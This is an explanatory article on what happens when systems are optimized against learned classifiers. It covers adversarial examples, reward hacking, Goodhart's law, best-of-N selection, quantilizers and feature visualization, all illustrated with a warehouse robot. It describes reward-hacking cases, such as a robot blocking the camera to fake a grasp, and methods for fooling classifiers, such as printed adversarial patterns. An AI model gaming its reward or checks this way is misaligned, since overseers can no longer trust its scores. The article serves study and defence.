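# Optimizing a system against a learned predicate and the adversarial examples it produces

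## What it means to optimize against a learned predicate

A learned predicate is a model trained to classify inputs by whether they meet some requirement, such as that a comment is not toxic or that a robot's gripper holds a cup. Engineers use such models when nobody can write the requirement down as a rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a car that has to slow down at stop signs. A formal rule would have to describe every stop sign, at every position and angle, in terms of pixels, and if anyone could write that rule, machine learning would be unnecessary. The paper instead proposes training a second network to recognize stop signs and using its output in the specification, which requires the car's network to output "decelerate" whenever the second network detects a stop sign.

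People tend to use a learned predicate for more than sorting inputs. They train a chatbot to produce replies that a toxicity model passes, or let a robot learn whatever movements a success detector scores highly. In both cases they optimize against the predicate, meaning that a search selects inputs, outputs or behavior by their score. The search often finds what people wanted, but it can also find inputs that the model misjudges, and people can't distinguish these outcomes from the score alone.

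### Intent, score and the two errors

Suppose a robot that carries crates through a warehouse may enter a marked walkway only when the walkway is clear, and a camera model is used to check this. Let x be a situation, consisting of the floor, whatever stands on it, and the camera above it. The intent I(x) is the requirement as people mean it, so I(x) = 1 if no person or object is in the walkway, and 0 otherwise. The score s(x) is the number the model computes from the camera image. The predicate passes x when s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold.

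The intent and the predicate disagree on some situations. A false accept is a situation with s(x) ≥ τ and I(x) = 0, and a false reject is one with s(x) < τ and I(x) = 1.

| | The walkway is clear, I(x) = 1 | The walkway is not clear, I(x) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicate passes, s(x) ≥ τ** | Correct accept: the floor is empty and the robot drives | False accept: a worker in grey crouches beside a grey shelf and the robot drives |
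| **Predicate fails, s(x) < τ** | False reject: a lamp's reflection on a wet floor scores like an obstacle and the robot waits for nothing | Correct reject: a pallet blocks the way and the robot waits |

One error can injure somebody and the other wastes a minute, so a sensible warehouse sets τ high and accepts some waiting. A high threshold works for borderline images from an ordinary day, but much less well when a search is used to raise the score, because the search can often reach scores far above any threshold the warehouse could practically use.

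The definition of x includes the camera because the intent concerns the walkway, but the model receives only pixels. Anything that changes the pixels can change the verdict, even if the walkway stays the same. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Instead, it placed itself between the object and the camera, and the learned reward model scored that as a success.

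### Four ways of optimizing

Skalse and colleagues use "optimizing" for any search process that yields a sequence of candidates and tends to move toward higher scores. The process does not have to find the best possible input. This loose sense fits all the cases that matter here.

The most direct way to optimize against a learned predicate is to change the input using the gradient of the score, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the score. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) change every pixel at once in a single step of fixed size ε. Their formula raises the model's training loss. The equivalent for raising a predicate's score is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇s(x)), with a minus sign to lower it. With ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, one such step gave a simple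 classifier an error rate of 99.9%. In the warehouse, somebody could compute a pattern of this kind and print it on a crate. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that a large fraction of altered images still fooled the classifier even after being printed and photographed with a phone, although they had made no allowance for the camera.

Another way is to steer a generator, a model that produces images or text. The predicate's score can guide each step of the generation, or an engineer can draw many samples and keep those that score highest. The warehouse might do this to get more training pictures of clear walkways.

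Training a policy searches over behaviors instead of single inputs. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more reward. If the reward is the walkway model's score, training pushes the policy toward any behavior that makes the camera image score as clear. Driving when the walkway is empty would raise the score, but so would approaching from an angle where a shelf hides the worker.

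Finally, test engineers search for violations with a falsifier, which varies the crates, lamps and people in a simulator until a run breaks the specification. Here, that means the robot enters the walkway while the score is below τ. Xie and colleagues go further by using a solver that either proves that no input breaks the specification or returns one that does.

### Which errors a search collects

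These searches push the predicate's score in different directions, and the direction determines which kind of error each can find. Optimizing a system to pass the predicate pushes the score up, so a successful search ends at an input that the predicate passes. If the predicate is wrong about that input, the error is a false accept. A search for violations pushes the score down and, when it succeeds, ends at an input that the predicate fails, so any error there is a false reject.

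In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made hardly visible changes to assorted photographs until a network labeled every one an ostrich. In a separate experiment, they altered photographs of cars until a car detector no longer recognized them.

The rule nearly follows from the definitions, and it does not determine how many of the finds are errors. A falsifier's find may be a real near-collision or a spurious counterexample, such as a reflection on a wet floor. As long as the falsifier relies on the same predicate, it cannot return a run in which the camera model misses a crouching worker, because that run counts as satisfying the specification.

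Compound specifications complicate the classification of errors. In the stop-sign example, a counterexample is an image on which the detector outputs "yes" and the car does not brake. The search pushes the detector's score up, so the detector errors it finds are false accepts, images without a stop sign. For the requirement as a whole, the same image is a false reject, because the check reports a violation even though the car had no reason to brake. Classifying an error therefore requires specifying whether it is an error of the detector or of the full requirement.

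### Adversarial examples, narrow and wide

Szegedy and colleagues coined "adversarial example" for a slightly changed version of an input that the model had judged correctly. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the model assign l to x + r while keeping all pixel values in their allowed range. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this narrow sense, defining an adversarial example as a small, well-crafted perturbation of a natural example.

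In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made fooling inputs from random pixels rather than from real images. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the images at random and kept those that a network scored highest, using only the score and no gradient. Within 50 generations, a network trained on handwritten digits gave at least 99.99% confidence to images that look nothing like digits. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool. When pixels varied freely, its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. An encoding that favors regular patterns raised the median to 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

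The same encoding had produced pictures that both people and the network could name when it was used on a website where people picked the images they liked as parents of the next generation. The encoding could therefore make recognizable pictures, and the difference was in who selected the images.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that small perturbations are one instance of a wider problem. They adopt the broad definition in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. They then consider how much freedom real attackers have. Some attackers must make changes that nobody can detect. Others only have to preserve the content, like a pirate who crops a boxing broadcast to get it past a copyright filter. Others can use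 any input that doesn't arouse suspicion. A spammer can write the whole message from scratch, as long as it carries the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition anything.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling real case in which an attacker would need an undetectable change, the kind closest to what the literature had studied. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker can also use a "test set attack", which means trying ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many published defenses made this attack easier because they raised the error rate on ordinary inputs. The paper also shows how little a defense against small changes might cover. The strongest defense then available for handwritten digits was tested on images in which only background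 pixels had been altered, leaving the digits legible. The defended model got none of the altered images right.

Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, dissents in part within the paper. He holds that the number of errors usually matters less to security than how easily and repeatably an attacker can find them, and he defends studying small perturbations as basic research. Small perturbations are also practical because a tiny change leaves the correct label the same, so people don't have to label each new input.

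Gilmer and colleagues were writing about security, but their argument applies even more to optimization without an attacker, because a policy in training doesn't need to stay close to an original image or avoid detection. If we keep the search in the broad definition but drop the attacker, "adversarial example" covers every input that a search finds and a model misjudges.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

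Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of policies. They call a proxy reward and the true reward hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms of equal worth, but its proxy reward counts only the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite order. But once the set of policies includes all those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant.

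That result concerns what could go wrong. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative, and they cite an experiment in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test, under which hacking has occurred when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than a base policy. In its example, a fleet of autonomous cars is rewarded for average traffic speed. The cars block the highway on-ramps, which keeps the highway flowing freely but makes the overall result worse than ordinary human driving.

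A false accept is an error on a single input, while reward hacking is a course of behavior. The warehouse policy may pass through a few false accepts and still do its job better than the policy it replaced. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) blurs this distinction by saying that hacking occurs whenever the learned reward for some state and action far exceeds the true reward. By that definition, a reward model with one such error counts as hacked before anyone trains a policy on it.

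Behind all of this stands Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later. *Embedded Agency* (2019) goes through four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished, and each has a counterpart in the warehouse:

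- Regressional: the score only correlates with a clear walkway, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: the very highest scores come from images unlike any in the training data, where the correlation no longer holds.
- Causal: brighter lamps may raise the score, and they remove no crates.
- Adversarial: somebody prints the pattern on the crate.

Reward hacking is Goodhart's law applied to a policy's reward, and Gilmer and colleagues also count adversarial robustness as an instance of the law. Calling it a "law" overstates how reliably it holds, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. In this model, if the error follows a normal distribution, only a very weak form of the law holds. If extreme values are much more common for the error than for the goal, higher scores among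 the top scorers go with worse results.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a sheet of transparent film lies on the walkway floor, and half the staff would call the walkway clear. I(x) then has no settled value, and neither error is defined. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an experiment that altered handwritten digits until people read them differently. An alteration counted as successful only if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label. The warehouse can set a similar threshold and leave any case that falls below it out of the count. Or it can decide that doubt means "not clear", which makes the film a false accept whenever the camera model passes it. That is a decision about the requirement, and a better camera would not have made it.

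Those digits also show that the narrow sense of adversarial example assumes a small change to an input leaves its correct label the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a reverse case, in which the correct label changes and the model's output stays the same. For example, a hand reaching out from behind a shelf alters few pixels but makes the walkway unsafe. Closeness to a known input is therefore decent evidence of the right label but does not guarantee it. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) points out that errors were easy to define for classifiers with fixed classes and are much harder to define for models that write free-form text.

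The other hard case involves no learning. A light beam at knee height across the walkway replaces the camera model, and the walkway counts as clear while the beam is unbroken, so a plank on the floor passes. Intent, false accept and the direction rule still apply, and a policy rewarded for an unbroken beam could learn to slide crates underneath it. Hand-written checks have often failed this way. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells how colonial Hanoi paid a bounty per rat tail, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

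Gilmer and colleagues grant that attackers can also fool hand-written algorithms and people. They study learned functions because these fail in counterintuitive ways that may not show up in the error rate on held-out data. Anyone can read the beam rule and list most of what it misses before a robot trains on it, but they can't do this with a camera model. Even so, reading a rule doesn't guarantee that people will foresee how it fails. In a well-known boat-racing game, the score came from a hand-written rule that anyone could inspect, yet the trained boat circled for power-ups instead of finishing the race.

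## Why search finds errors that random testing misses

Nobody can list a camera model's mistakes by reading the model, so engineers test it on random inputs, count the errors and report a rate. But a model with a very low error rate can still have an error close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built such a case in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They took random points from two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions and trained a network to tell which sphere each point was on. The task is artificial, but the correct answer is defined exactly, so nobody has to judge whether the network is wrong.

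After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million fresh ones, so its error rate was below about one in seven million, with 95% confidence. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by starting from a random point, moving it in the direction that raised the network's loss, and rescaling it after every step so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its correct label. The search found errors, and on the inner sphere the nearest one was on average 0.18 away from a random point. The two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

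Language models have a similar gap, because testing them usually means sampling a few replies. If a model gives a harmful reply once in a million tries, ten replies per prompt will almost never reveal it, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when asked once, and 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. However, the judge that counted replies as harmful was a learned model with a threshold, and 10,000 samples give it many chances to err, so some of the increase may come from its mistakes.

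Random sampling often cannot show that a language model's rate of harmful replies is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers generation toward harmful replies to obtain a tighter lower bound on that rate, still with a guarantee.

### Directed steps in many dimensions

Suppose the warehouse camera produces images of 100 by 100 grey pixels, so each one is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. In one image a worker crouches in the walkway, and the model correctly fails it. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each pixel, 1% of the noisy copies pass. These copies are false accepts because the worker is still there.

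Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work out how far away the nearest error is if a flat boundary separates passes from failures. The errors then fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of the boundary. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer to it, and along that single direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation 1, however many pixels there are. If 1% of the draws cross the boundary, it must lie where 1% of the bell curve remains, which is 2.33 standard deviations out. In general, the distance is

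d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the noise's standard deviation, μ is the error rate in noise, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the area to its left.

Each of the 10,000 pixels contributes a variance of 1, so a typical noise vector has length √10,000 = 100. Nearly all of this length lies in directions that do not affect the verdict. A search that follows the gradient moves only in the direction that does, so it reaches a false accept with a step of 2.33, about 2% of the length of the noise. A random step of length 2.33 would typically move the image only about 0.02 toward the boundary, so testers who try small random changes will find no false accepts.

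Even if improving the model cut its error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million, the boundary would move only from 2.33 to 4.75, which is still small compared with 100.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model erred 1% of the time and used gradient search to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance they found was close to the prediction. The largest deviations came from an adversarially trained model, whose errors were farther away than predicted. The formula can also overestimate the distance to the nearest error. For one photograph of a panda, it predicted a particular wrong label at distance 0.246. A search for that label found it at 0.189, but a search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

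The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for a given error rate, no error set is farther from the typical noisy image than a half-space. It gives no guarantee about the distance from the clean original. Gilmer and colleagues prove a similar bound for the spheres. If a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. The networks they trained came close to this limit.

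The bounds apply only to models that make some errors, so they don't make errors inevitable. A simpler network whose form suited the sphere task exactly learned it perfectly from unlimited data. Trained on only a million points, the same network passed 20 million random tests, but a search could still find errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another construction that classifies the spheres almost perfectly even under attack. Real images may be arranged quite differently from a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

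Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled visual classification task that is less artificial than the sphere experiment and has nearly unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors clustered near the true boundary between classes, where people also hesitate, but search found obvious mistakes almost everywhere. When they restricted the search to the data manifold (the inputs the task can actually produce), 90% of these errors disappeared, and the rest looked like difficult test cases. In the sphere experiment, however, the errors were on the manifold. A prior that keeps a search near realistic inputs may therefore remove most of the false accepts in one task and few in another.

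### Picking the highest score

Best-of-N selection draws N candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. It collects errors without using a gradient. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winner scores about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6 on average.

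V and X have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the winner's true value is about 2.3. Selecting on V directly would have given a true value of 3.24. Selecting on the score is still much better than picking at random. If a candidate meets the intent when its true value is at least 1, about 4% of winners fail the intent, compared with 84% of random candidates.

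The result depends on how often the error takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Formally, e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. One example is Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. Half of its values lie within 0.82 of zero, compared with 0.67 for the standard normal distribution, so a small test would not easily tell the two apart. But they give very different winners:

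| Distribution of the error | Winner of 1,000: score | Winner of 1,000: true value | Winner of 1,000,000: score | Winner of 1,000,000: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t) | 27 | 0.1 | 850 | 0.004 |

The heavy-tailed scores are medians because a few enormous scores would dominate the average. With normal errors, a high total most likely comes from V and X both being fairly high, whereas with heavy-tailed errors it most likely comes from a single enormous error, which can happen to any candidate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of candidates that score above a threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", though the winner in this model is no better or worse than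 a random candidate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* would class it as weak Goodhart, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, rather than strong Goodhart, in which it does harm.

Light tails aren't enough either, because the argument also requires V and X to be independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for those with a true value between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every true value. Yet the highest scores come from mediocre candidates with large positive errors, and the winner's expected true value tends to 0. A camera model could behave this way if it were accurate on empty and crowded walkways but erratic on half-blocked ones.

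Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a learned reward. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, measured by the KL divergence, an average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, the trained model can copy it nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero. If true usefulness is light-tailed, its average stays near the original model's level.

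Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous result on random tokens. A gradient-guided search for high-scoring sequences reached a reward of only about 2.2, compared with 0.33 for ordinary output. This is decent evidence that rewards in those two models are light-tailed, but the search covered a minute part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't establish, light-tailed errors. Other researchers have found that true quality declines as optimization continues, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value depend on each other in those cases.

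### A cap on the damage

Best-of-N selection has an advantage that gradient search lacks, which is that the winner is always one of N ordinary draws. Let e be the share of draws from the base distribution that are false accepts. The winner can be a false accept only if at least one of the N draws is, so

Pr(winner is a false accept) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^N ≤ N · e.

With e = 0.1% and N = 100, the bound is 10%, and the exact chance that the pool contains a false accept is 9.5%. The winner is a false accept that often only if false accepts outscore every correct candidate. If they score like everything else, the winner is a false accept 0.1% of the time, as with a single random draw. The bound makes no assumption about tails or independence, but at N = 1,000 it reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

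The same reasoning covers any search whose results can be compared with a base distribution. Suppose a search returns x with probability Q(x), the base distribution gives x probability P(x), and Q(x) ≤ K · P(x) for every x. Summing over all false accepts shows that the search returns one with probability at most K · e, where e is the false-accept probability under the base distribution. K bounds the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). For best-of-N, K equals N, which follows from the exact formula for the winner's distribution in *BOND* (2024).

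Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a method around such a bound. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost. For the warehouse, a 0.01-quantilizer gives the same 10% as best-of-100, because it keeps 10 of every 1,000 candidates, and if one of the 1,000 is a false accept, it can make up at most a tenth of those kept.

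Using a predicate as a plain filter is also a kind of quantilizer. If the warehouse draws candidates until one passes, its density ratio is one divided by the pass rate. With a pass rate of 20% and e = 0.1%, 0.5% of accepted candidates are false accepts. Drawing 100 candidates and taking the one with the highest score could raise that to nearly 10%. The extra optimization is worthwhile only if higher scores still go with better results. Squashing the score into a range from 0 to 1 would make no difference, because the same candidate would still score highest.

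A cap of this kind makes random testing useful again. If testers draw 3,000 candidates and find no false accept, they can be 95% confident that e is below 0.1%, and they can work out how much selection the model tolerates. On the sphere network, best-of-1,000 selection would end at an error in at most about one run in 7,000. Gradient search found errors on the same network even though random testing had found none.

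Gradient search has no such cap because it can return points that the base distribution practically never produces. In the noise example, random noise in 10,000 dimensions essentially never has a length as small as 2.33, even though an image that close to the original looks less extreme than a noisy copy at distance 100. No finite K then covers the search, and the search can end at a false accept every time even if the false-accept rate is one in a billion. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes the general point for continuous sets of actions, where each single action has probability zero under the base distribution. An algorithm that picks one best action therefore has no guaranteed minimum performance, even if it optimizes a weighted mix of reward and closeness to human behavior.

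Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using hand-written proxy rewards and human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one game, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which limit the search, beat the reinforcement learners in all three games. But imitating the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games, and in the hopping game only the most selective quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation.

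The cap also helps little if the base distribution already contains many dangerous actions, because a small multiple of a large risk is still large. Errors also add up over repeated choices. A robot that makes 30 choices in a shift, each with a 10% chance of a false accept, can expect three false accepts. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

### Manheim and Garrabrant's variants

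The four variants of Goodhart's law map fairly well onto these mechanisms. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model the regressional variant as a measure equal to the goal plus normally distributed noise, as in the example with 1,000 candidates. They say it is unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact. It is also fairly harmless. *Embedded Agency* suggests handling it with Bayesian reasoning, which here means halving the score. This removes the expected overestimate of the winner's value without changing the ranking.

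Extremal Goodhart has two forms. In "model insufficiency", a simplified relationship learned from ordinary cases fails under selection because the terms it left out become important. In a "change in regime", the relationship changes beyond some point, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in storms stronger than it was built for. Gradient search against a learned predicate fits model insufficiency best, though the search can leave the ordinary cases by moving only a short distance.

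Heavy-tailed error doesn't fit neatly into the variants of Goodhart's law. As in regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, but selecting for high proxy scores barely improves the goal. The variants classify failures by cause, so knowing the variant is not enough to predict whether more optimization will help.

The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law need only selection among existing states. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and the simplest is to set the measure directly, as a teacher does by changing grades without teaching anything. A robot that blocks the camera's view does the same. The density-ratio bound still works if the base distribution consists of the robot's possible actions and testers judge the outcomes of those actions, but not if they only test the camera on photographs taken before the robot arrived.

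In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that such agents work through the other variants. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes the category as too broad and notes that it is defined by agents, while the regressional and extremal variants are defined statistically. The distinction is still useful for the cap because someone who can plant candidates in the pool, for example by printing patterns on crates, changes the base distribution, so the e that testers measured earlier no longer applies.

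### Search without an adversary

People in AI alignment often compare Goodhart's law with adversarial examples, but one skeptic has objected that the comparison is weak. An attacker looks for an input that the model gets wrong, while an optimizer only looks for a high score. The optimizer may end at an input that the model misjudges, but on this view the two cases have little in common except that models make errors. The skeptic also argues that the usual adversarial setup resembles a choice between two options, one of which somebody picked because it would fool the model, and that such choices rarely arise otherwise.

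In the normal-error example, suppose that a score of 2 is enough to pass. An attacker who can see the true values could choose the worst of the roughly 80 candidates that pass, which has a true value of around −0.5. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate from the same pool gives a true value of about 2.3. Ordinary optimization can therefore do well with a predicate that an attacker would easily defeat, so a successful attack is weak evidence that ordinary optimization will fail.

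The objection is much weaker when errors are the easiest route to a high score. When error is heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring inputs are those with the largest errors, even if no one was looking for errors. The evolutionary search of Nguyen and colleagues produced its unrecognizable "digits" using only the score. In gradient search, an attacker and a designer can run the same calculation, since both change the input in the direction that raises the score. The difference is that the attacker keeps the worker in the walkway, while the designer would be glad if the search moved the worker out. The gradient doesn't favor moving the worker, though, unless the designer has limited the search to changes that a camera could really see.

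The bound N · e holds with or without an adversary, because it covers every way of choosing one of N draws, including a choice made to cause harm. An adversary changes how close the result comes to the bound. Without an adversary, the designer also controls the search and can choose the base distribution, measure e and stop at 100 draws, but nobody can make an attacker do the same.

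## Artifacts in feature visualization

Researchers often study an image network through feature visualization, which means generating an image that makes one part of the network respond as strongly as possible. The part may be an output, such as the score for "starfish", or a unit inside the network, meaning a single neuron or a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the whole image. In its simplest form, feature visualization is a gradient search with no limit on how much the image can change. Researchers aren't trying to fool the network, but the search still tends to produce images that look like static.

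### Climbing from noise

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, describe the basic procedure, known as activation maximization. Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on image x, which is a single number. The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient of a(x) for every pixel, and moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises a(x):

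x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η is the step size. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps, and the researcher looks at the final image. For the warehouse camera, x would start as grey static and a(x) would be the "clear" score.

Yosinski and colleagues call the patterns that optimization produces "hacks", and list extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of a motif without any overall structure. Pixel values become extreme because the update doesn't limit them and, as long as the unit responds roughly linearly, every step pushes the same pixels in the same direction. Copies appear because they also raise the score. When Nguyen and colleagues removed repeated elements from their evolved images, the network's confidence often dropped a little.

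The fine patterns, called high-frequency because the brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next, are harder to explain. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively trace them to the fact that photographs contain much more broad shape than fine detail. In the first layer of their network, the five filters for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4. For a unit in the next layer to use both kinds equally, its weights on the fine filters must be about 17 times larger. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so if the filters are otherwise alike, each step adds about 17 times as much fine pattern as broad pattern. The fine part then raises the activation by 17 × 17, or nearly 300, times as much as the broad part.

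In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) suspect that another cause is the way many networks skip or merge pixels at regular intervals as they shrink the image, which leaves a checkerboard in the gradient. They say they don't fully understand the effect.

Nguyen and colleagues evolved some images and made others by gradient ascent, starting from the average training photograph plus a little noise and stopping once the network gave the target class 99.99% confidence. Most of the gradient-ascent images were unrecognizable. The evolved images had some colors and patterns associated with their target classes. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, which did not require a whole animal or ball.

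Many of these images also fooled networks that the search had never used. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave 64% of the images the same label as the first, although both were at least 99% confident on only 6%. Networks of two different designs gave the same label to 17 to 21% of the images, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. When the search used the average score of three designs, it still found images that scored 90% or more for 231 classes.

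### Keeping the image realistic

Nguyen and colleagues attributed the static to the use of a classifier, which divides up the space of all possible images and may assign "starfish" a far larger region than photographs of starfish occupy. Yosinski and colleagues suggested that earlier searches may have used too weak a prior. They applied a correction r after every step, x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x), to pull the image back toward something realistic. They tried four corrections: shrinking all pixel values, blurring, zeroing faint pixels, and zeroing pixels that contributed little to the activation. They kept four of 300 random combinations of settings and reported that one could nearly always guess the class from a set of the resulting images. Some of the beetle images had structure spanning more than 100 pixels, so the classifier had evidently learned more about a beetle's shape than one would guess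 from the static.

Olah and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. Frequency penalties suppress sharp differences between neighboring pixels, either directly or by blurring, but they also suppress real edges. Random transformations shift, resize and rotate the image slightly before each step, so a pattern that works only at one exact alignment no longer scores well. Their own recipe rotates the image by at most 5 degrees and resizes it by at most 5%. Learned priors are models of real images. For instance, a researcher can search only the images that an image generator can produce.

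Olah and colleagues also run the gradient search on waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and the Fourier transform computes the strength and position of each wave. They rescale the waves so that broad and fine ones have equal energy, and they remove the correlations between colors. This changes which direction is steepest, so the search runs faster and can reach different images, but it doesn't change which images score highest. They could not tell whether the method rules out the fine patterns or only delays them, though it still seemed to reduce them with every other remedy switched off.

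These remedies worked less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the Fourier method to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The images had far more energy in their fine waves than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so the search can change only the phase, the position of each wave's crests. They did this because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

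To test whether the images help people, Fel and colleagues showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate a given unit more. Participants who had seen MACO images of the unit chose correctly more often than those who had seen images made with the Fourier method. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than participants who had seen no images.

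*Probing the Probes* (2025) visualizes the directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts such as "cat". It reports that plain maximization still often gives high-frequency artifacts, and uses the random transformations of Olah and colleagues to avoid them. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) write in *VITAL* that even current methods often yield unrecognizable images with repetitive patterns. To fix this, they use another prior, which matches the image to the distribution of real images.

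### What a strong prior hides

Suppose that every photograph of a clear walkway in the warehouse's training data shows a yellow line on the floor, and that the camera model has learned to respond to the line. The highest-scoring photographs show empty floors with yellow lines, so an engineer can't tell from them whether the model responds to the empty floor or the line. An unconstrained search might return a mess of yellow stripes, and the engineer could guess the flaw from that. A search inside a generator trained on the same photographs would return a realistic image of an empty walkway with a yellow line, whether the model had learned to respond to the empty floor or the line.

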